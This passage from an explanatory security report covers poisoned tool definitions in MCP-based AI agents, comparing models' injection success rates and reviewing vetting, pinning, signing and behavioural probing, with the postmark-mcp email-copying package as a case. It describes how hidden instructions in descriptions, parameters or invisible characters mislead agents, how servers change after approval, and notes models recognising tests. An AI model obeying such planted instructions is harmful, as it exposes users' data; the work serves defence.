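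Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. They also found that models that completed more of the users' tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57 across 13 models). But every run included an attack, and even the best model completed only 21.2% of the tasks. A model that gets stuck early may never reach the step the attacker wants to change, so its low attack success rate may have little to do with caution.

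The 2026 results differ by provider. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, Anthropic's newer models all had vulnerability rates below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates above 12%. Mistral's Large 3, however, was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, Large 2, and also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Taken together, these results don't support a general rule that more capable models are more susceptible or that newer models are safer.

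Shaikh and Montaruli think the provider's investment in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, matters more than the model's size or age. This fits their table, but they did not observe how the companies trained their models. They acknowledge that differences in how models process text and long contexts could also contribute.

The test method can greatly affect how vulnerable a model appears. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9%, and among the most resistant in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, at 3.6%. The newer test counted an attack as successful only if the framework actually sent the call, and it did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack. R1 may have resisted the attacks, or it may have had trouble using tools in that setup. Running the same tasks without poisoned tools would help distinguish the two.

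*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on attacks through WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The results suggest that better models help with only part of the problem. When attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description, newer models usually did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate of one such attack fell from 35% to 17%. When attacks exploited the way tools are registered, newer models still failed 94% to 100% of the time. The model has little opportunity to notice these registration attacks, so the software around it has to stop them.

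### Attackers who try again

Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, whereas a real attacker can try different wordings and keep whichever works. A malicious server also has many opportunities, since it sends its tool definitions to every user who connects. If an attack on Claude Fable 5 worked in 0.4% of cases, a server with a thousand users would still mislead about four of their agents on average.

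If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's measurements of how often strong attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.5. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than independence would predict, probably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. Testers therefore can't calculate the effect of repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate and have to measure it directly.

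How easily an agent is misled also depends on its setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

More recent models do considerably better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) records no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In Shaikh and Montaruli's fixed test, the rate for Opus 4.8 was only 1.5%. More attempts should raise the success rate,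 but the two tests also used different attacks, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the extra attempts.

Claude Fable 5, the most resistant model in the July test, has a more mixed record elsewhere. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), its system card says that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between Opus 4.8 and another model, Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the model's resistance to prompt injection among its safety regressions. These accounts are compatible if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 improved on Opus 4.8 without matching Mythos Preview.

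OpenAI's models resist some kinds of attack better than others. Its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers two models released that October. According to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and Luna 95.80%, while both scored above 99.7% on a test of whether they obey the right source when instructions conflict. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the previous generation, with low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Anyone assessing a tool-using agent should look for results on attacks that arrive through tools, since a near-perfect score on direct attacks gives little information about them.

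These system-card tests are also an imperfect substitute for a test with a malicious server, because they mostly cover hostile content that an agent comes across, not poisoned tool definitions. A product may also perform differently from the model inside it. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.

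### Where fixed tests fall short

Published attacks become less useful for testing over time. Developers may have trained newer models on them or on similar examples, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a low rate in their test may partly reflect this. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on commonly used robustness tests for the tests to reveal remaining weaknesses, so OpenAI trained a separate model to search for new attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli cite another automated method, AdapTools, which adapts its attacks and succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed ones.

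Some models can also tell when they are being tested. 鲍 reports that, in OpenAI's tests of whether models obey warnings, the models increasingly recognised the test and sometimes mistook its obstacles for prompt injection. A model that is suspicious of an artificial-looking setup might be less careful in ordinary office work. Realistic file names, tasks and tool descriptions reduce this problem, but testers can't be sure they have removed it.

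The planted-secret method detects only theft. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure corrupted data or disrupted work, and each run consisted of a single request. An agent could score 0% and still report Tesla's figures as Johnson & Johnson's, or follow an instruction that takes effect several requests later. To detect wrong answers, a tester needs tasks with known correct results, as in MCP-SafetyBench.

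An operator can adapt these methods at modest cost by planting a fake secret in a copy of the real setup, with the same model, framework, tools and permissions. The operator should run each task with and without the poisoned tool, several times each, and record the full arguments of every call. Many of the models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had no fixed version number, so a provider could update one without changing its name. A result from July may no longer apply to the model with the same name in December, so the test is worth repeating on a schedule and after any announced update.

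## Vetting a tool before connecting it

A poisoned tool can easily mislead an agent, so tools need checking before an operator connects them. The useful checks, in order, are whether the agent needs the tool, who publishes and maintains it, whether anyone can read its code, whether its description matches that code, whether its name collides with another tool's, and whether it can run locally. It is less clear who should do these checks.

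### Who does the checking

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the weaknesses they found to four organisations whose software sits between tool servers and models. They filed five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five.

When the maintainers of MCP's software kit received a report about tools that change after approval, they replied that the protection is the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". That is reasonable, since a malicious server has no reason to announce that it has changed. But a reviewer can only catch what is visible, and in the WhatsApp demonstration the stolen messages were past the edge of the dialog.

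LangChain received two reports. It replied to the first that its library should pass on a server's information exactly as supplied and was not the place for validation. The second concerned a function that skips checking a tool's inputs against its schema, and LangChain closed that report as intended behaviour. A library that quietly edited descriptions could break legitimate tools, and its developers can't know which instructions a given application needs. These are good reasons not to alter the text, but weaker reasons not to offer an optional warning.

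Microsoft, replying for AutoGen, said that the attacker must already control a server and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. AutoGen is related to AG2, the fork in the attack tests, but is a separate framework. deepset, which makes Haystack, also considered the issue a matter of trusted configuration. It expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other service, and it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. Both companies' position makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, but much less sense for someone who installs one from a public list.

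Public registries offer little help with vetting. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by the security vendor OX Security, covers 15,465 listings in five public registries. OX found no registry that reviewed servers before listing them. The user, or in a company usually the security team, therefore has to check a tool before connecting it.

### Need and publisher

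Leaving out a tool the agent doesn't need removes all of that tool's risk without losing anything useful. A connected tool is a risk even if the agent never uses it, because its description still reaches the model.

The need for a tool can also change. The NSA gives the example of a weather server that is set up without restrictions and later repurposed to handle sensitive data, such as information about people at a location. An approval should therefore specify what the tool is for and what data it may be used with. The NSA suggests grouping public tools with public data and keeping them apart from tools that handle health or financial records. It also recommends keeping an inventory of every connected server and regularly scanning the network for unapproved ones.

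The NSA advises favoring supported projects when choosing a publisher. MCP's documentation lists many popular servers as no longer maintained, including some that work with files, web browsers and development tools. Even if an abandoned server isn't malicious, nobody fixes its flaws, and a stranger may be able to take over its address. OX found that 2.3% of the 5,095 distinct hostnames in its sample no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, and could send back new tool definitions.

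### The postmark-mcp package

The email-copying package postmark-mcp, discovered in September 2025, shows why the publisher's identity matters. Postmark, an email delivery service, had publicly shared the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had not released it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it on npm under the same name.

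Koi found the malicious line in version 1.0.16, after fifteen harmless versions. The line blind-copied the developer on every email, so neither the model nor the user received any sign of the extra copy.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions would represent only about two days of history. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The theft therefore went on for about eight days before the public learned of it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, followed a day after Koi's findings. The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept forwarding users' emails.

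Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, each at an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation can download a package many times.

The simplest check, looking for the package in Postmark's official documentation, would have stopped it from the start. Postmark advises customers to avoid any package that claims to come from the company but does not appear there.

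| Check | Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 | Version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the package in Postmark's documentation | Not listed | Not listed |
| Read the code | Nothing malicious | Extra recipient on line 231 |
| Scan the tool descriptions | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |

It would have been better to check whether Postmark acknowledged the package as its own. Looking into the developer's background would probably not have helped. Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub.

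### Reading the code

The NSA advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers, especially newer ones. For a remote server, this review may cover the wrong program because, as OX points out, the operator can run code that differs entirely from the code in the public repository.

A reviewer can read the code that a local server will run, but most servers also depend on dozens of packages written by other people. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had fixed to a single release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles cryptography. The program that launched the server ignored the project's list of exact versions and downloaded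 dependencies again from a public registry whenever it rebuilt the installation.

Corelight then examined 35 servers and found that 23 recommended an installation method with this problem. The company avoided the problem on five servers by installing each one once, from a list of exact versions, and starting that copy directly. It started the five servers 457 times in total over two weeks, and the installed packages never changed. But frozen packages also miss security fixes, so someone has to keep updating and reviewing them.

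Software can do some of the reading. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a large survey of MCP servers in which researchers checked 294 of their code scanner's findings by hand. The scanner's overall precision, the share of its findings that were real problems, was 56%. Precision was 79% to 93% for problems with a simple, recognisable form, such as a dependency with no fixed version. It fell to between 17% and 24% when the scanner had to work out how the program would later use a value, for example whether some text would end up in a system command. A person still has to read most findings of this second kind before acting on them.

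### Scanning descriptions

A tool's description may not match its code, even when the developer has no malicious intent. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found mismatches in 9.93% of tools, and 35% of servers had at least one. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases, perhaps because developers repeat the same habits and templates across a server's tools. A mismatch is a good reason to look more closely at a tool, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

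Many scanners don't make this comparison and look only for suspicious wording in the description. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner of this kind with three simple checks and ran it on the 45 scenarios from their attack test and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| A command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 | 6 |
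| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the hostile text was outside the tool's description, for example in the tool's result. In others, the description presented the instruction as a policy, used another language, referred to a file path or contained invisible characters. The encoding check caught nothing because the encoded text used an encoding it did not cover.

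Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, for example to recommend a different tool for reading text files. Unusual length and apparently encoded text caused the other three. Since the command check produced every catch, dropping the other two checks would have reduced the false alarms from nine to six without losing any catches in this test.

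These rates would produce mostly false alarms in a collection where few tools are poisoned. Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 tools, of which 10 are poisoned:

$$10 \times \frac{20}{45} \approx 4.4 \text{ catches} \qquad 990 \times \frac{9}{125} \approx 71.3 \text{ false alarms}$$

The scanner would catch about 4 poisoned tools, miss about 6, and raise about 71 false alarms, so only one alert in 17 would be correct. A clean result would lower the chance that a tool is poisoned only from 1% to 0.6%. Still, a reviewer can read the 75 flagged descriptions in a day, so the scanner could help them decide where to start.

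The rates come from test scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli chose to cover many techniques, regardless of how often each appears in real attacks. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any one of its descriptions, and some scenarios had several. The figure of 10 poisoned tools in 1,000 is an assumption for the example.

Cisco's mcp-scanner did worse in another test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that the scanner's text-matching rules flagged 15.9% of sessions in which a tampered server had a confirmed harmful effect and 16.3% of sessions in which no attack took effect, so the scanner did no better than chance. Trained detectors that used records from the operating system's kernel, which show what a program did, caught more than 92% of the harmful sessions with at most 5% false alarms. These detectors need a running server,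 so an operator using one for vetting would have to run the tool in a sandbox before connecting it.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes false alarms in another product, Cisco AI Defense, to a model that reads tools' descriptions but not their code and labels tools unsafe because they are powerful. A tool for deleting files will look dangerous to such a model even when it does what the user wants.

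### Replacing the publisher's description

An operator can also discard the publisher's description and generate a new one from the code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. It addresses hidden instructions and also descriptions that exaggerate a tool's quality so that the model prefers it to a competitor's. In the paper's example, two real servers offer tools for looking up code documentation. One tool's description contains phrases such as "highest quality" and strongly encourages models to use it for any coding task, so the model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other. A scanner that looks for malicious commands would miss such a description because it contains none.

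TRUSTDESC works in three steps:

1. SliceMin finds the function that runs when the agent calls the tool, and follows the chain of other functions it can reach. A language model then removes code that this particular tool can never use. For example, a tool for making Excel charts shared code with an option for changing the chart's style, but the tool never used that option. Without this step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly concluded that users could change the style.
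2. DescGen removes the programmer's comments and cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters, because a publisher could hide advertising or instructions there. Another model removes promotional words from the names that remain. A model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the code.
3. DynVer tests the new description by turning its claims into small tasks for an agent to carry out. A model judges from the log whether each claim was true. In one case, the draft claimed that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error instead, so DynVer removed the claim and stated that the formula must begin with an equals sign.

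Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 servers. With the original descriptions, an agent completed 175 of 208 tasks (84.1%). With the generated ones, it completed an average of 182.5 (87.7%) across the four models that wrote them. Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have given those descriptions a slight advantage. Even so, replacing descriptions doesn't seem to make tools harder to use. Many of the originals were poor, and seven of the tools had no descriptions of their inputs.

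The cheapest commercial model took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per tool. The most expensive cost 10.6 cents, and the slowest took 97 seconds. The operator spends this time and money once for each version of a tool.

To test security, Ye and colleagues collected seven published examples of poisoned or misleading tool descriptions, including those of Invariant Labs' number-adding and trivia tools. None of the generated descriptions contained the harmful instructions or exaggerated claims. They checked this by reading the descriptions and did not run the attacks against an agent.

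The researchers also tested an attacker who tries to influence the new description by changing names in the code. Over 15 rounds, a language model renamed functions and variables in 12 tools to make them sound better than otherwise identical originals. The agent chose the renamed versions between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate showed no upward trend, which the researchers took as evidence of resilience. However, an attacker could keep the names from the best round, although some of that round's advantage may have been luck.

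An accurate description doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the safer tool. When Ye and colleagues removed the security checks from a tool and offered it alongside the original, the agent still chose the weakened version 41.6% of the time.

The system's main limitation is that it assumes a tool's code does nothing overtly malicious. Ye and colleagues leave overtly malicious code to malware scanners. A faithful description of postmark-mcp 1.0.16 might have mentioned the extra recipient, but they did not test cases like this. TRUSTDESC also needs the source code, so it can't check a remote server, and the current version handles only Python and TypeScript. The researchers had to drop eight of the 20 servers in their initial random sample because those servers were remote or required paid accounts. DynVer runs the tool to test it, so an operator should use DynVer only in a sandbox.

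### Name collisions

A name can mislead the person installing a package, as postmark-mcp's did, or the model choosing a tool. A similar case in June 2026 involved Supabase, a database service that publishes its official MCP server under a name beginning with the company's prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) records that someone else registered mcp-server-supabase, without the prefix, so a user who left the prefix out of the installation command would get the wrong package. On installation, that package sent details of the user's computer to an outside address. The address included the word "canary", so this may have been an experiment, but a thief could have used the same method. Copying the full package name from the publisher's documentation prevents this mistake.

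A model can call the wrong tool when two connected servers offer tools with the same name. The NSA warns that clients often have no way to specify exactly which tool to use, so an outside server's tool can override a legitimate one. Before connecting a server, an operator can compare its tool names with those already in use and reject any duplicates, as Pydantic AI does automatically. The operator should also look for near matches, since an attacker can choose a similar name instead of an identical one.

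### Local or remote

The NSA recommends running servers locally where possible, and always preferring a local server for private data. It also recommends listing approved servers in an internal registry for staff to use. Installing a server locally lets the operator read the code and decide when to update it, whereas a remote server's owner can change it at any time. It can also be hard to tell where a remote server is. In the OX survey reported in The Hacker News, 15.6% of hostnames led to machines outside the United States. Another 0.45% used consumer services that route traffic to a personal computer, probably often in someone's home.

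A local server does not necessarily keep data on the machine. The postmark-mcp package ran on its users' computers and still sent their emails out. Local programs may also have far more access than remote ones. On the administrator's workstation that Zorz describes, the MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Any malicious code in the servers' dependencies would have had the same access.

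Whether to run a tool locally or connect to it remotely depends on the tool. A server that handles private records should run locally, after a code review and with limits on what it can reach. For a weather service whose code nobody has reviewed, a remote connection may be safer, because the provider receives only the agent's requests and cannot read the user's files directly.

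## Catching a tool that changes after approval

A review covers a tool only as it was at the time. Afterwards, the server can send a different tool definition, or the program behind the same definition can change, often without prompting the user again. The NSA warns that a harmful change may go unnoticed because servers can constantly make small improvements in the background.

Published servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* compares successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About half (51.1%) changed the description, packages or address they advertised, and 370 (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. The study does not establish how many of these changes were malicious, and a company that switched hosting providers would also be counted as moving to a different host. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the client has to check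 for itself whether a tool's description has changed.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a tool can change after approval: a replaced description, a redirected address, altered code behind the same interface, a compromised dependency, and a series of changes each too small to cause alarm. A client can detect a replaced description by comparing the new definition with the approved one. If it also records the server's address, it can detect a redirection. Altered code and compromised dependencies may leave both the definition and the address unchanged, so finding them requires testing what the tool does.

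### Pinning the definition

With pinning, the client stores a fingerprint of the tool definition the user approved and compares later definitions with it. The fingerprint is usually a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly write a different text with the same hash.

The fingerprint should cover every field the model reads: the tool's name, description, and input and output schemas, including each parameter's description. It should also cover annotations, because a client may rely on a label such as "read-only" when deciding whether to ask for approval. An attacker could put instructions in any field the fingerprint leaves out. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, found that one scanner, mcp-scan, had pinned only the tool's description. Such a fingerprint would miss instructions placed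 in a parameter's description, one of the attacks Shaikh and Montaruli tested.

Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and scanners. They found none that asked for new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, although they could not determine how two of them behaved. The code editor VS Code kept the old approval as long as the tool's identifier stayed the same. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for developers, can flag any change, but only if the developer turns the check on.

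The client should compare fingerprints every time it fetches a tool list, before the new text enters the model's context. Since July 2026, each list has specified how long the client may reuse its copy. An example from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets this period to five minutes, after which the client fetches the list again. Servers can also announce a change before then, but under the new revision of Model Context Protocol, only subscribed clients receive these notices. A malicious server can withhold them, so a client can't treat the lack of a notice as evidence that nothing has changed.

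The July revision also recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order. A client can avoid false alarms from reordering by sorting each tool's fields and then fingerprinting each tool separately.

Comparing hashes takes very little compute, so there is little reason to check only the servers that seem most likely to change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about a tenth of those whose descriptions changed later. About half of the changes were on servers too new to have a history.

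When the fingerprints don't match, the safest response is to keep the new definition from the model and refuse calls to the tool until someone has compared the two texts. The client needs to store the approved text as well as its hash, because the hash shows only that something changed. It should also display invisible characters, since an attacker can hide instructions in them. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy that works roughly this way. It hides a suspended tool from the model, gives a reason when it refuses a call, and suspends all of a server's tools if the server's identity changes. The check must also handle its own failures safely. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and tools, requires every component to deny a request when an error occurs.

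### Too many questions

Most changes are routine, so users who see a prompt for every one may learn to click "approve" automatically. Ameur and colleagues measured how often such prompts would appear by installing 604 releases of 39 server packages and comparing each release with the next.

| | Official reference servers | Popular third-party servers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive releases | 337 | 228 |
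| Tools with a changed input schema | 87 | 1,110 |
| Tools needing new approval if the whole definition is pinned | 109 | 1,895 |
| New approvals per release | 0.3 | 8.3 |

An operator with five of the third-party servers, each releasing one update a week, would face about 42 questions a week on average, not counting those about newly added tools. Pinning local servers to exact versions would at least let the operator answer the questions in one batch when they choose to update, but operators can't choose when remote servers update.

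Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a new schema lets the agent supply values it couldn't supply before. In one real update, a tool for running commands gained an optional input that selects the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have passed the update. But the agent could now choose a different shell, and a user who had approved rules for commands in one shell could no longer be sure what those commands would do in another. Under the proposal, this change would need new approval, while a change that only narrowed the permitted inputs would not.

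Across all the releases, the rule would have prompted the operator 645 times, compared with 1,197 for pinning the input schema and 2,004 for pinning the whole definition. However, it ignores changes to descriptions, so it would have accepted the trivia tool's new description in the WhatsApp demonstration. Ameur and colleagues designed it to control the agent's authority and left hostile descriptions out of its scope. In 807 cases, the description changed but the input schema did not. An operator who also reviewed those would avoid at most about a quarter of the 2,004 prompts, so protection against tool poisoning still requires people to read a lot of changed text.

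A matching fingerprint proves that a tool's definition is unchanged, but the program behind it may still have changed, and even a careful reading of the definition won't reveal that. In a staged test, Ameur and colleagues altered a tool's behaviour without touching its schema, and the attack succeeded under every rule they tried, including pinning. Adding the extra recipient in postmark-mcp also required no change to a definition.

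Pinning also treats the first approved definition as correct. If that definition was already poisoned, the client will raise an alarm only when the definition changes, even if the change removes the poisoned text.

### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose in *ETDI* that providers sign their tool definitions. The provider creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and gives clients the public key, for example through a trusted registry. It uses the private key to sign the whole definition, including the description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Clients can then use the public key to verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

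Under ETDI, any change to a tool's definition requires a new version number and a new signature. The client checks the signature, then looks for an earlier approval.

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has not seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same content | Continues without asking |
| The approved version number with different content | Records possible tampering and asks the user |
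| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on policy |

An operator could reasonably be stricter in two of these cases. A definition that changes without a new version number breaks ETDI's rule, so the client could block it instead of asking the user. It could also block older versions, since an attacker might bring back a properly signed version with a known flaw.

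Signing helps most against impostors and against attackers who take over a server without getting the provider's private key. It doesn't help if the provider is malicious or the attacker has stolen the key. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version with his own key, including the malicious one. A client would have detected the problem only if it required Postmark's key.

Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server code after approval, so that the tool searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the files it finds. The definition and version number stay the same, so the signature remains valid. ETDI tries to cover some such changes by letting the definition include a hash of the tool's interface contract, a formal description of the requests and responses that its underlying service supports. A changed contract would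 require a new version. But a provider can change the code without changing the contract, and a dishonest provider can keep publishing the old hash. Enforcing the tool's approved permissions gives better protection in the wallpaper case, because those permissions did not include reading documents.

ETDI also prompts users often, because each new version needs their approval. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the work of managing keys and the need for both providers and clients to adopt the system. They published a working implementation but no measurements of how well it stops attacks. The July 2026 revision of MCP did not add signed definitions, although MCP's Security Interest Group lists signed statements of server identity among its topics.

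### Signed messages

Signatures can also protect individual requests and results. MCP relies on encrypted connections, which protect a message only between the two ends of each connection, so a gateway that relays the message could alter it. The NSA recommends putting a signature inside the message, along with an expiry time and information that lets the recipient detect a repeated message. Without the expiry time and repeat detection, an attacker who had captured a valid payment request could send it again.

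Microsoft's gateway specification uses HMAC-SHA256 with keys of at least 256 bits. The sender and the recipient share one secret key, which the sender uses to compute a code from the message. If the code is correct, nobody without the key has altered the message. An outside investigator can't use the code to prove which of the two parties wrote the message, because either could have computed it. A signature made with a private key can provide evidence of who wrote the message.

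Neither method proves that a message is true or harmless. A weather server can sign a false temperature. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration sent its description over its own connection and could have signed it correctly.

### Comparing answers over time

To detect altered code, the client has to call the tool and examine its answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares a tool's current answers with those recorded when the operator first approved it.

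When a tool is admitted, ProbeID generates test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values, options listed in the schema, and inputs with and without the optional fields. The system sends up to 512 probes to the trusted tool. It removes fields that normally vary from the answers, such as timestamps and request numbers, then sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals so that harmless differences don't count. It stores the resulting answers as a reference.

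For a later check, ProbeID sends some or all of the stored probes to the current tool and calculates the average difference:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\left(f(x_i),\, r_i\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of probes, $x_i$ is a probe, $f(x_i)$ is the tool's current answer and $r_i$ is the stored one. The difference $d$ is 0 for matching answers and at most 1. If only one tool is available under the trusted name, ProbeID accepts it when

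$$\hat{\Delta} \le s + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The term $s$ allows for natural variation in a tool's answers and is 0 for a tool that always gives the same answer. The square root allows for chance in which probes are selected. Chen and colleagues set the error level $\delta$ to 0.05, which makes this allowance 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512.

$d$ can be calculated by exact comparison, which counts any difference as 1, or by structural comparison, which counts the share of the answer that differs. In one test, a replacement for a speed converter got one of several fields wrong in its answers to 81% of the probes. The average difference was 0.81 by exact comparison and 0.16 by structural comparison. With 32 probes, exact comparison would therefore normally reject the replacement, while structural comparison would accept it. Structural comparison is more useful for tools whose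 answers naturally vary a little.

If the system uses only some of the probes, it should choose them at random and keep the choice secret. A malicious server that can predict which probes it will receive can answer those correctly and give false answers to other inputs.

### The agent test

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP servers. The tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. For the attack, the researchers replaced these servers with altered ones that had the same names and tool definitions, so pinning would not have detected the change. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model.

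The researchers recorded each call and later sent the same input to the genuine server. They counted a call as corrupted if the agent had received a value the genuine server would not have returned. They left out calls they couldn't compare, such as ones that returned images. In this test, ProbeID used structural comparison and every stored probe.

| Servers | ProbeID | Comparable calls | Corrupted calls | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
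|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Off | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Genuine | On | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | Off | 1,476 | 93 (6.3%) | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | On | 1,159 | 20 (1.7%) | 9 of 16 | 102 |

ProbeID reduced the rate of corrupted calls by 73% but the number of affected tasks by only 40%. The agent made dozens of calls per task, and a single wrong value was enough for a task to count as affected, so removing most of a task's corrupted calls still left it affected. Without ProbeID, 15 tasks were affected, with about six corrupted calls each. With it, nine tasks were affected, with 20 corrupted calls in total, or about two each.

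Even a low rate per call is therefore a serious problem for long tasks. If each call independently had a 1.7% chance of corruption, a task with 72 comparable calls, the average with ProbeID on, would have about a 72% chance of at least one corrupted call:

$$1-(1-0.0173)^{72} \approx 0.72$$

The actual share was 56%, because the corrupted calls were concentrated in some of the tasks.

All 20 came from two tools, with ten calls each. One calculated the determinant of a matrix that the agent had stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used invented names, so the genuine and altered tools both replied that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converted several quantities at once, and its complicated input format allowed the generator to produce only seven different probes, none of which used a conversion that the attacker had changed. Both altered tools matched every reference answer, so repeating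 the same probes would never have exposed them. For tools like these, an operator could write probes by hand, for example by storing a matrix and then asking for its determinant.

The benchmark scored every task as successful under all four conditions, so the wrong values did not show up in the score. The researchers ran each condition three times, and each time 15 tasks were affected without ProbeID and 9 with it. The sample is still small, at 16 tasks on four servers.

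The check required 126,428 probe calls during the attack. In a separate run, exact comparison with 32 probes per check gave similar protection with 8,412 calls, about a fifteenth as many. It left 22 corrupted calls and eight affected tasks. Exact comparison suited these tools because they gave consistent answers.

### Honest changes and hidden ones

Real tools also change their answers for innocent reasons. Chen and colleagues repeatedly checked 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and seven gave different answers although the servers' version numbers did not change. Three were weather tools with new data. Another recommended documentation pages, and its answers moved steadily away from the reference until they no longer matched at all. The other three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation, because the server's developers had not specified which version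 of a library to use. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

An operator using ProbeID would have to investigate differences like these and record new reference answers after each legitimate change. In another test on 38 tools, the researchers reworded error messages, and ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose answers changed as a result. ProbeID can also miss small changes. When the researchers altered about one answer in twenty, it accepted 14 of 22 local tools at the original threshold, even with all 512 probes. It detected these changes with a stricter threshold that the researchers added later.

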